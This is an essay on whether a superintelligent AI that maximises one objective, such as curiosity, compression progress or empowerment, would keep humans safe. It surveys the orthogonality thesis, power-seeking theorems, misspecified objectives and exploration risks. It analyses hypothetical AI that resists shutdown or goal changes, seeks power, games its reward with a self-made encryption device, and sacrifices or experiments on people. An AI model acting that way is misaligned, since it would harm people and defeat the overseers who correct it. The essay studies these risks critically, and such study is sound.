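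Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a point in favour of convergence. They find both broad convergence and almost no convergence more plausible than the common view that, after enough reflection, humans would agree with one another but AIs would not agree with them. They argue that shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to the same precise view. Agreement would need a stronger cause, such as better arguments for the correct view or something about good experiences that makes anyone who has them see that they are good. Either could influence an AI as well. Still, they place more hope in a smaller group that finds the right view and bargains with everyone else.

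### A shared morality that might not protect people

Even if all sufficiently capable reasoners do converge, the numbered argument doesn't establish what they would converge on, and it contains no reference to human beings. Müller and Cannon think that some arguments, for example within an evolutionary framework, support the claim that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't wish to advocate it. Dung remarks that if extinction really were best, people probably ought not to resist it. Concluding that convergence would keep people safe therefore requires a further premise, that the moral truth favours human survival.

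A morality can even give people full weight without protecting them. Suppose a town of 1,000 people uses enough energy to run 50,000 digital minds, each as happy as a townsperson. An AI that maximised total happiness would count each townsperson as much as each digital mind, but it would replace the townspeople with digital minds. A morality that included a right not to be killed would forbid this. Moral realism is compatible with either morality. Chalmers similarly wrote that if an AI valued people only because it valued all conscious or intelligent life, people's chances of survival would be unclear at best.

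Petersen's version does better here because the goals the AI has to reconcile include those of its builders. But he extends this to the goals of all creatures, including animals in factory farms, where over 70 billion land animals had been slaughtered by 2025, according to Forethought. An AI that took these animals' interests seriously might demand large changes in how people live.

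## The case against: goals, intelligence and values come apart

Petersen's argument applies to an AI that still has to work out what its goal is, whereas most sceptics start with an AI that already has a definite goal. They doubt that greater intelligence would improve the goal, and they expect the AI to gather power and neglect whatever the goal leaves out.

### What the orthogonality thesis says

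In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore surpass every human at these skills and have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

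The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation. Suppose that moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. A machine could still plan very well if it lacked the faculty needed to understand them, or if another desire overrode its moral motivation. Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, may be irrational, but she could still be an excellent planner. Someone who accepts moral realism and internalism can therefore accept the thesis, as long as they don't count moral insight as part of intelligence.

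In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong summarises his argument for a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. First, he argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical ideals such as AIXI and as physical machines. Second, he argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Finally, he extends this to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or through other machines.

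These are all claims about what is possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Separately, he thinks a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than human-like values. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts as fair the objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. The thesis therefore counts against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must become moral, but it leaves open whether training on some well-chosen objective would usually produce a kind machine.

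Advocates of curiosity or empowerment also need something like the thesis to be true. If intelligence determined an agent's goals, nobody could rely on a superintelligence to stay curious.

### Why many goals favour the same means

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI will have certain tendencies, which he called basic drives, unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argues that some things improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

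An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to survive. It will also calculate more if it keeps that goal, which gives it a reason to stop people from changing the goal. Better reasoning, better technology, and more matter and energy would all speed up the work.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit the resources an AI would seek. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use spare resources to keep checking the count. Each check would raise its expected score less than the last, but it would have a reason to continue as long as no other action scored higher. Bostrom accepts that helping people might, for a time, be the best way to pursue such a goal. But if the AI later expected to do better by destroying them, it would do so immediately.

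Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent has reason to change its own final goals. An agent that wants others to trade with it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. Self-interest would then have produced a value that remains after the benefit is gone. But the change would protect only those the agent had made promises to, and it would work only if they could inspect the agent's goals.

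Southan, Ward and Semler dispute one item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI might resist correction less than Bostrom fears, but its designers could also be less sure that it would keep a good objective.

### Counting the goals that favour power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem related to the one Franzmeyer and colleagues relied on. They describe the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that move the agent between them. They then keep the states and actions fixed and consider the best behaviour under different rewards.

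Suppose an AI must choose between two branches. The left branch leads only to an end state in which its operators have permanently switched it off. The right branch lets it choose later among three other end states. The AI maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only its end state matters.

If the four end states have rewards drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each has a 1/4 chance of having the highest. Three of them are on the right, so the right branch has a 3/4 chance of being best. If the right branch had 99 end states, the chance would be 99%.

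The theorem counts arrangements of rewards rather than relying on random draws. For any four different rewards, there are 24 ways to distribute them among the end states, and the right branch is best in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They prove that when one set of end states contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. (Where an agent can settle into a repeating pattern instead of a single state, the theorem compares sets of those patterns.) An agent maximising average reward will therefore tend to avoid any particular end state, including being switched off, when it has others to choose from. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

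The theorem has limits, several of which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It concerns perfectly optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas real AI systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe everything. Designers also don't choose rewards by shuffling them. The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If we modelled the fork with three ways of being switched off, each branch would have three end states and the probability would fall to 1/2.

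Gaining power can also take an agent out of its way. Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could achieve across many possible goals. In one of their examples, one road leads to a place from which the agent can reach three end states, and another leads more directly to two of those states. The first road gives the agent more power, but the direct road is best for two-thirds of possible goals.

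### Wanting power and pursuing it

An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible wouldn't stop to improve its mind or hoard resources, since either would delay the milk.

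Gallow tests this objection by imagining a superintelligence whose desires come at random from all possible desires, and working out which choices it would be more likely to make. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

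*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is somewhat more favourable to the convergence thesis. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can choose, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. Survival is often such an option, because a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. But in real choices, one option seldom offers everything the other does, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

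His proof relies on a choice like this. Four outcomes are possible, and an agent can choose either a veto or a boost. With the veto, it rules out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. With the boost, it raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6.

| | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
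|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes one of the four outcomes | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please does better with the veto, and one that is hard to please does better with the boost. We can't tell which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing which kind of agent it is.

This difficulty largely disappears if the agent has a chance to gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve as both the veto and the boost. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already have very good prospects without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. Where many rivals limit one another, as in today's world, he thinks convergence may predict little. The general argument is therefore stronger against the claim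 that one objective is enough at any level of capability than against the modest claim that some systems will behave well in some conditions.

One person's power doesn't always reduce other people's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who would all defer to anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power tends to limit another's.

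Other critics dispute the inference from useful goals to dangerous behaviour. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, doubts that existing accounts of what it means to promote a goal can support this inference. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an AI cares so little about its effects on people that it would accept humanity's complete loss of power in order to gain power itself.

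This reply is a good defence of AI in general, but it does little to support the case for a single objective. An AI with many values might leave people alone because seizing power would violate most of them, but an AI that maximises one quantity would leave them alone only if doing so raised its score.

### When power is the objective

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks power directly, rather than as a means to something else. At the fork, being switched off gives an agent an empowerment of zero, while the junction on the right gives it log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent that maximises its own empowerment therefore always prefers the right branch, whereas an agent with a random goal prefers it three times out of four.

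Hayashi and Takahashi compare two regions that offer the same short-term reward, but one gives the agent more control. An agent that cares only about this reward might be indifferent between them, while an agent that seeks empowerment chooses the region with more control.

They also make a broader claim about AIXI. They start from Self-AIXI, a variant that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. As Self-AIXI learns, the gap between its policy and the optimal one shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi connect this gap to variational empowerment, an approximation of empowerment that a program can estimate:

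variational empowerment = mutual information between actions and future states − gap from the optimal policy

When the gap closes, the two sides of this equation are equal even without the last term, and the paper concludes that an ideal agent also maximises empowerment. Closing the gap makes the approximation accurate, but it doesn't show that the agent moves to states where the mutual information is larger. Hayashi and Takahashi support that step with an informal argument, not a theorem. They report no experiments, and they assume unlimited computing power and an agent whose hypotheses include the true world. Their narrower point about agents that maximise their own empowerment doesn't depend on any of this, because empowerment measures control.

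They warn that even an AI scientist seeking truth out of pure curiosity could have this problem. However, they treat curiosity and empowerment as closely connected drives, and the two can favour different actions. Their argument also doesn't apply directly to an AI that maximises people's empowerment, although Cannell accepts that such an AI would first need power of its own.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another risk of making a means into an objective. Suppose a research AI earns 1,000 points for curing a disease, but must then do 10,000 days of routine work before it can attempt another cure. It averages about 0.1 points a day. Because research needs computing power, its designers also give it one point for each day it holds a large computing cluster. The AI now earns the most by holding the cluster forever and curing nothing, even though a day of holding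 it earns only a thousandth of the reward for a cure. The copilot that hovered instead of landing failed in a similar way.

### Values with many parts

A defender can still hope to find a single objective whose maximum includes good lives for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this is very unlikely because of what he calls the complexity of value. He argues that human values have many parts that don't reduce to one another, and that losing just one can ruin the result. In one of his examples, an AI that understood everything about what people enjoy except that repetition bores them might find the best possible hour and make everyone repeat it forever.

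How much people lose depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI provides nine perfectly and the tenth not at all. If the scores are added, people get 90% of what they could have had, but if they are multiplied, people get nothing. Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for parts that the others depend on. Without consciousness, for example, nobody could enjoy the rest, but a world without chess might still be very good.

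Defenders can reply that complex values may have grown from simple drives. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and this one criterion helped produce friendship, music and concern for strangers. Cannell's view that many human drives approximate empowerment fits this reply. If human values began this way, an AI might also develop complex values from a simple start, without anyone listing them.

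Sceptics answer that the same drives would have led to different values in different conditions. Natural selection also produced the cuckoo chick, which pushes its hosts' eggs out of the nest. Bostrom expects that even an intelligent alien would probably have motives related to food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and perhaps worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these things. The more prosocial motives on his list come from group life, so a drive to survive would not be enough to produce them.

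Someone who wants an AI to develop human values from simple drives would therefore have to recreate the conditions that gave rise to those values in humans, which might include a long childhood and companions of roughly equal strength. This could be possible, but choosing conditions for the values they produce is an indirect way of specifying values.

Evolution also produced a different kind of agent from the one that defenders of a single objective propose. Natural selection shaped human values by favouring traits that left more descendants, but people don't try to have as many as they can. They use contraception and adopt strangers' children. An AI that did maximise its single objective would give up any kindness that lowered its score.

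### Goods that the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the things people value when an objective leaves them out. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, such as health, beauty or free time, and are better off with more of any of them. The robot's objective depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot keeps raising its score until it is as close as possible to the highest score the world allows.

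Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles in a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out will be at its minimum, even though the objective doesn't directly reward lowering it. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and get a higher score.

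They give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The recommendation system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the lowest possible value for each attribute is zero, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

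| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes everyone better off, because revenue and engagement started out too low. After the midpoint its score keeps rising, but the total benefit falls and ends up lower than at the start. Someone who judged the objective by its early results would have approved it.

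The second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. The neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for any level of benefit, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit without people falling below that level of benefit.

For example, suppose a power station's owner values electricity and water quality equally but tells an AI to maximise only electricity. If each extra unit of electricity always lowers water quality by one unit, the total benefit never changes. The condition fails, and omitting water quality does no harm. But if the first unit of electricity lowers water quality by one unit, the second by three, the third by five, and so on, each unit after the first leaves the owner worse off, and the loss has no limit if the water can keep getting dirtier.

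Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two approaches that can prevent this outcome, neither of which relies on a single narrow objective that never changes. One is to make the robot's objective cover the whole state of the world, for example by penalising large changes to any attribute, including those nobody listed. The other is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals as they see where resources are going. In the website example, an overseer who changed the objective at the midpoint could keep the gain from 16 to 20.

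A single objective can depend on many attributes, as human empowerment depends on health, wealth and knowledge. But human empowerment leaves out pain that doesn't limit what people can do, and the model implies that an AI would leave that pain unrelieved whenever this freed resources for more empowerment.

The model also assumes that every good left out of the objective competes with the goods in it. Advocates of curiosity and complexity as objectives deny this, arguing that free and healthy people produce knowledge or variety that nothing else could. If they are right, an AI could lower its score by making people worse off, and these theorems would no longer show that a powerful optimiser would do so.

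## Is a world with flourishing people the maximum, or only better than an empty one?

Musk argues that a curious AI would value people, but he compares them only with Martian rocks and a few extra robots. An AI that maximises a quantity compares every world it can bring about and chooses the one with the highest score. A world with people could score far higher than an empty planet and still score lower than some other use of the same matter.

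### Dividing a hundred units

The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from either side of the debate. An AI with the goal of getting as much information as possible has 100 units of resources, such as land and energy. It gives h units to people and m units to machines such as telescopes and laboratories. The table shows which division produces the most information under three assumptions about how much people and machines each produce.

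| Information produced | Units for people | Units for machines | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + 3m | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| √h + 3√m | 10 | 90 | 31.6 |
| √h + 10√m | About 1 | About 99 | 100.5 |

In the first row, every unit that the AI moves from people to machines adds two units of information, so it moves them all. People are left with none, even though a world with only people would score 100 and an empty one would score 0.

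The other two rows assume diminishing returns, so the AI learns less from the tenth telescope than from the first. The AI does best when an extra unit would add the same amount whether it goes to people or machines. With the second formula, those amounts are about 1/(2√h) for people and 3/(2√m) for machines. They are equal when m is nine times h, which gives people 10 units. If machines improve until the 3 becomes a 10, m has to be a hundred times h, and people get about one unit. For any coefficient k in front of √m, people's share is 1/(1 + k²).

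Using square roots favours people because it makes the first small amount of resources extremely productive. If the total were ln(1 + h) + k ln(1 + m) instead, people would get nothing once k passed 101.

None of these formulas measures how well the people live, since h is only the amount the AI devotes to them. Ten units might keep a few people in comfort or many in prison cells, and the AI would choose whichever it learned more from.

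### Other things to do with people

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might also compare the two by letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happened.

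The control group is the most plausible of these, because it follows from ordinary statistics. Suppose an AI is studying how poverty affects inventiveness in a town of 1,000 people. If inventiveness varies equally among the poor and the comfortable, the variance of the AI's estimate is proportional to 1/a + 1/b, where a is the number of poor people and b is the number of comfortable people. With 500 in each group, the sum is 0.004. With only 10 poor people, it is 0.101, about 25 times as much. An AI whose only objective was an accurate estimate would therefore make half the town poor.

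The AI's reason for leaving people some freedom wouldn't prevent this, because an experimenter only sets people's circumstances and then watches what they do. The townspeople could still respond to poverty however they liked.

Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and run simulations of people in contrived situations. The simulated people might be as crude as the residents in the game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, study the copies for a while, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

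The argument for this prediction doesn't justify so much confidence. A crude simulation can show only what follows from the details its maker included, and the AI would have to know which details matter before it could rely on one. It would need to check its simulations against real people, but not eight billion of them, and it might not need any once the simulations passed.

Humans would also compete with other creatures for the AI's resources. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting. If returns diminish, an AI that values variety would want both, but that preference gives it no particular reason to favour humans. If it could make 99 other kinds of creature, each as informative as humans, it would divide its 100 units of resources equally and humans would get one.

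An AI might even be interested in people for the wrong feature. If fingerprints were the most complex and unpredictable thing about us, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people sludge.

### Better sources of truth

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have a broader objection to curiosity. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths and the AI would put their resources to other uses.

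The evidence for this is about people as colleagues. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the supplement, says that a human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI often diagnose patients less well than the AI does by itself. If this pattern spreads to research, an AI would gain little from the experiments people run and the questions they ask. But these results don't show how much an AI could learn by studying people, just as an anthropologist may learn a great deal from villagers who couldn't help her write her book.

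The supplement's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that a superintelligence could build other minds to study, and that for almost any set of values the most fascinating ones wouldn't be human, because there are very many possible minds and it would be a coincidence if ours came first. This is persuasive when the AI scores minds by what they do next. It is weaker for a measure such as logical depth, which counts a long history that a newly made mind would lack. Even then, the AI might be content with records. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it preserving human brains, or keeping a file that lists how our atoms used to be arranged.

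### A device that makes discoveries to order

Yudkowsky put the same objection to Schmidhuber in person. The New Atlantis (2009) reported live on Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour. In a later talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky recalls Schmidhuber proposing that an AI should increase the compression of its environmental data, because both science and art do this. In the question session, Yudkowsky agreed that science does so, but said the AI could do far better by building a device that encrypts a simple stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and later reveals the key.

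Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a random 256-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the AI has to store all million bits. When the device reveals the key, the AI can replace the stream with "a million ones, encrypted with this key". If it already has a description of the encryption method, it needs little more than the 256 bits of the key and saves over 999,000 bits. The lamp that changed every second saved 970 bits, and only once. The device can pick a new key and start again, and the AI can build as many devices as it has room for.

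Schmidhuber's measure rules out ordinary noise because no observer can ever compress it. It doesn't rule out the encrypted stream, which becomes compressible once the key arrives. The AI built the device and knows in general how it works, but it can't shorten the stream without the key. When the key arrives, Schmidhuber's agent earns a reward for every bit it saves.

A defender can avoid this problem by changing the measure. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could try every key and find the right one from a long enough stream, so it would learn at most 256 bits from the device each time. If the device chose its keys at random, those bits would contain no information about how the world works, and the knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues would ignore them as it ignores coin flips. The device therefore exploits limited computing power, but every real AI has that limit.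 A new measure would also have its own maximum, which somebody could find.

Looks (2010) draws a milder conclusion in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. He credits Rayhawk with the point that some things that are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition don't interest humans. Looks adds that people like having their rewards arranged so that they aren't satisfied too soon, often more than they like compression progress itself. If so, a drive for compression would reproduce only part of human curiosity.

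Yudkowsky and Soares think Schmidhuber made a common mistake. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, also from the supplement, they guess that he noticed how friendliness to people would partly achieve an AI's objective, and never asked what would achieve more of it. They compare this with an old puzzle in biology about why foxes hadn't evolved to eat fewer rabbits and so avoid famine. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favored groups with smaller populations. Some beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some cannibalized larvae, but none evolved to eat less.

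The beetle experiment shows that a process can meet a sensible-sounding target in ways its observers would never have thought of. That possibility is enough to support the objection to Schmidhuber, although one experiment can't establish how often an optimiser's solution will horrify people.

Schmidhuber's predictions are less reassuring for people than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They describe him as arguing that AI would by default be fascinated by humanity and protect it. In the 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, he expected some AIs to remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but most to be more interested in space. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it, and would find others of their own kind the most interesting source of information.

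### Curious agents in games and a maze

Researchers have built agents that run on curiosity alone, though only in small simulated worlds. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested them in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games. The agent received no points from the game and no signal that a game had ended. Its reward was the size of its error in predicting what it would see next.

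Some of the results for curiosity look encouraging. One version of the agent scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although it was not trained on the score. It also avoided dying, because death sent it back to the start of the game, which was already familiar. When curiosity drove both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they crashed the software.

Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty tends to earn points because game designers make new things appear as the player progresses, which limits what these results can show. In a few games the curious agent did worse than random play. They also note that death is "just another transition" for such an agent, which avoids it only if what follows is boring. The same agent would have a reason to die in a game where death led somewhere new.

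Their best-known experiment tested a long-standing worry that an agent rewarded for prediction errors would never stop watching a television that shows random channels. With 32 equally likely channels, each button press would give the agent 5 bits of surprise, while a corridor it has already learned would give none. The experiment used a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. Agents trained only on this reward never found it, but agents that were also curious usually learned to reach it every time.

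The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent a button to change the channel at random, which slowed learning drastically. With enough training, some agents still overcame the distraction and learned to reach the goal reliably. But they also had the goal's reward to draw them away from the television, which a purely curious agent wouldn't have had.

Defenders have a good reply to this experiment: use a measure that ignores noise. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews several. Information gain, learning progress and compression progress all fall to zero when nothing is left to learn. Another method trains several models and sends the agent where their predictions disagree. After enough training, the models all predict the same odds for the television's channels, so the agent moves on.

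These remedies deal with the television and with Alexander's worry that an AI might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex. They don't deal with control groups, simulations or lizard-people, which all contain plenty to learn. The encryption device was designed to defeat one of the remedies, compression progress.

They also make it more likely that the AI will lose interest. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask how an AI could tell which subjects will be worth studying further. They imagine it trying increasingly complex models of a fixed body of data, where a breakthrough is a model that suddenly makes the data much shorter to describe. After d bits of added complexity without a breakthrough, the chance of another is roughly 2⁻ᵈ, apart from a correction that depends on the size of the data. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly affect this chance, but ten more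 bits without a breakthrough cut it by a factor of about a thousand.

An AI that followed this rule would drop human history after a period of learning little from it, however much it had learned before. The proof concerns the best possible models, and most of the running times it involves are too long for any physical computer. But the trend also appeared in experiments on three simple computing systems. People can also keep producing surprises, unlike a fixed body of data.

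Another remedy would keep people interesting to the AI. The OMNI system uses a language model to judge what is worth learning next, and the model has learned human ideas about this from human writing. An AI with such a judge might well prefer a village to an encryption device. But its designers would have produced that preference by giving it human opinions about what matters, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that those opinions would match what an AI could learn from.

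### Agents that must try everything

Even an AI that finds people fascinating might destroy them by experimenting. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about this risk for reward-seeking agents with a strong guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In any world that a computer could simulate, such an agent will eventually do as well as any agent could from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a pit it can't escape therefore counts as optimal even if it does nothing useful there.

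To meet this guarantee, the agent can never stop experimenting. Suppose it has pulled a lever nine times without benefit and decides never to pull it again. In some possible world consistent with everything it has seen, the tenth pull brings the highest reward forever. An agent that never pulls again would fail in that world, which would break the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of pulls. The agent therefore keeps trying every course of action, as long as it keeps encountering circumstances that allow it.

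Suppose a course of action has at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster each time an agent takes it. The chance of avoiding disaster is at most 37% after 100 tries, 0.7% after 500, and 0.004% after 1,000, and it goes to zero over unlimited time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any event will either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it. They conclude that the agent will either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, in which case they call it incapacitated.

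The loss of humanity would also count as an event if it changed what the agent senses. It would be good for this event to become inaccessible, because the agent could then no longer kill everyone.

The proof needs one assumption, that the real world offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Otherwise, an agent might find such a way and stop exploring. But the known agents with this guarantee keep trying everything even after finding one. One of these agents, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq's inquisitiveness as distracting it from maximising reward.

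The theorem doesn't cover every curious agent. Orseau and colleagues showed that a pure knowledge-seeker avoids traps it can't escape, and that result still stands because their agent isn't guaranteed to find the best reward in every possible world. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that maximises expected reward, such as AIXI, because it may decide that more exploration is not worth the risk.

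Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has an even chance of never giving a reward; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action once gives an average of 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt gives an average of at most 0.46, so it stops trying. One of the researchers made a similar decision as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough and was bothered that he could never safely find out.

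This helps people only if the AI has something to lose. The agent in the example stopped because it had a steady reward to protect. An AI that wanted nothing except knowledge would weigh a dangerous experiment only against what else it might learn.

The paper's own solution is to leave all exploring to a mentor, whom the agent consults less and less over time. This is safe only because somebody chose a mentor who wouldn't do anything terrible.

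### How far the other replies reach

Musk can still reply that sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources. Schmidhuber notes in *Falling Walls* that the Earth's living surface receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. If the AI's resources are all of the sun's light, returns follow the square-root formula, and machines are k times better than people at producing information, people's share is 1/(1 + k²). That share stays above a billionth until k reaches about 31,600, so people could keep everything they now use even if machines were thousands of times better. This is the most hopeful result the resource example can give, but it depends on diminishing returns. Without them, people get nothing, however little they need. The result also assumes that living people are the best use of the human share, and an AI might use that share for tanks or simulations.

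The argument from irreversible loss is strong while an AI can't bring people back. Scans of people would weaken it, because an AI that could rebuild humanity from a file would lose little by deleting the original. The scans might have missed something, which would be a reason to wait. But the argument protects only what the AI couldn't recover. It doesn't rule out making a control group suffer for twenty years, because the AI would lose no information by doing so.

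Uncertainty also protects people, as it protected the village in the valley, but the AI could resolve it by studying a sample of them. A farmer who isn't sure which of two wheat varieties grows better will plant a few rows of each and use most of the field for whatever looks best now. Similarly, a few thousand people might be enough for the AI's study.

A last reply is that no real AI will search every possible world. An AI that considers only familiar options may never think of an encryption device, and people may be the most interesting thing it considers. The curious agents in the Atari games behaved acceptably in a world that offered few alternatives. This reply supports the modest claim that a curious AI of limited ability might treat people well.

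It doesn't extend to more capable systems, because they have more options and a different one may score highest. In his MIRI talk, Yudkowsky imagines an AI built to produce smiles. At first its only option is to make people happy. As it grows more capable, its options expand to include drugs, then altering brains, and finally filling space with molecular smiley faces. He compares testing the early version to drawing balls from one barrel to predict what will come out of another.

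A designer could try to keep the list of options short by forbidding the AI to search beyond a certain point. She would then have to decide which options were off limits or how good a result was good enough, so the AI's choices would no longer depend on the single objective alone. She would also have to make the limit last, since almost any maximiser has a reason to improve its search for better options.

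## When do self-interested maximisers cooperate?

The curious AI that divided a hundred units between people and machines treated people only as something to spend resources on. But people can also help an AI, refuse to help it or fight back, and an AI that accounted for this might get a higher score by treating them well. Game theorists and some moral philosophers argue that cooperation needs no moral objective, because agents that care only about their own payoffs will cooperate whenever each of them gains by it. How much this protects people depends on when cooperating with them benefits the AI.

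### Two farmers

David Hume described two neighbours, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs help with his harvest, but neither likes the other, and the one who gets help first has no reason to return it. Both foresee this, so they work alone and lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the story as an early version of the game.

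In the usual version, the farmers choose at the same time. If both help, each gets 3. If neither helps, each gets 1. If only one helps, he gets 0 and the other gets 5. A farmer who will never see his neighbour again does better by refusing, since he gets 5 instead of 3 if the neighbour helps and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour doesn't. Both therefore refuse and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had helped.

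Things change if they farm side by side for years. Let δ be the weight that a farmer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It can be below 1 because he is impatient or because one of them might move away. Each farmer warns that he will help until the other refuses once, and then never again. The choice is then between these two totals:

Helping every year: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

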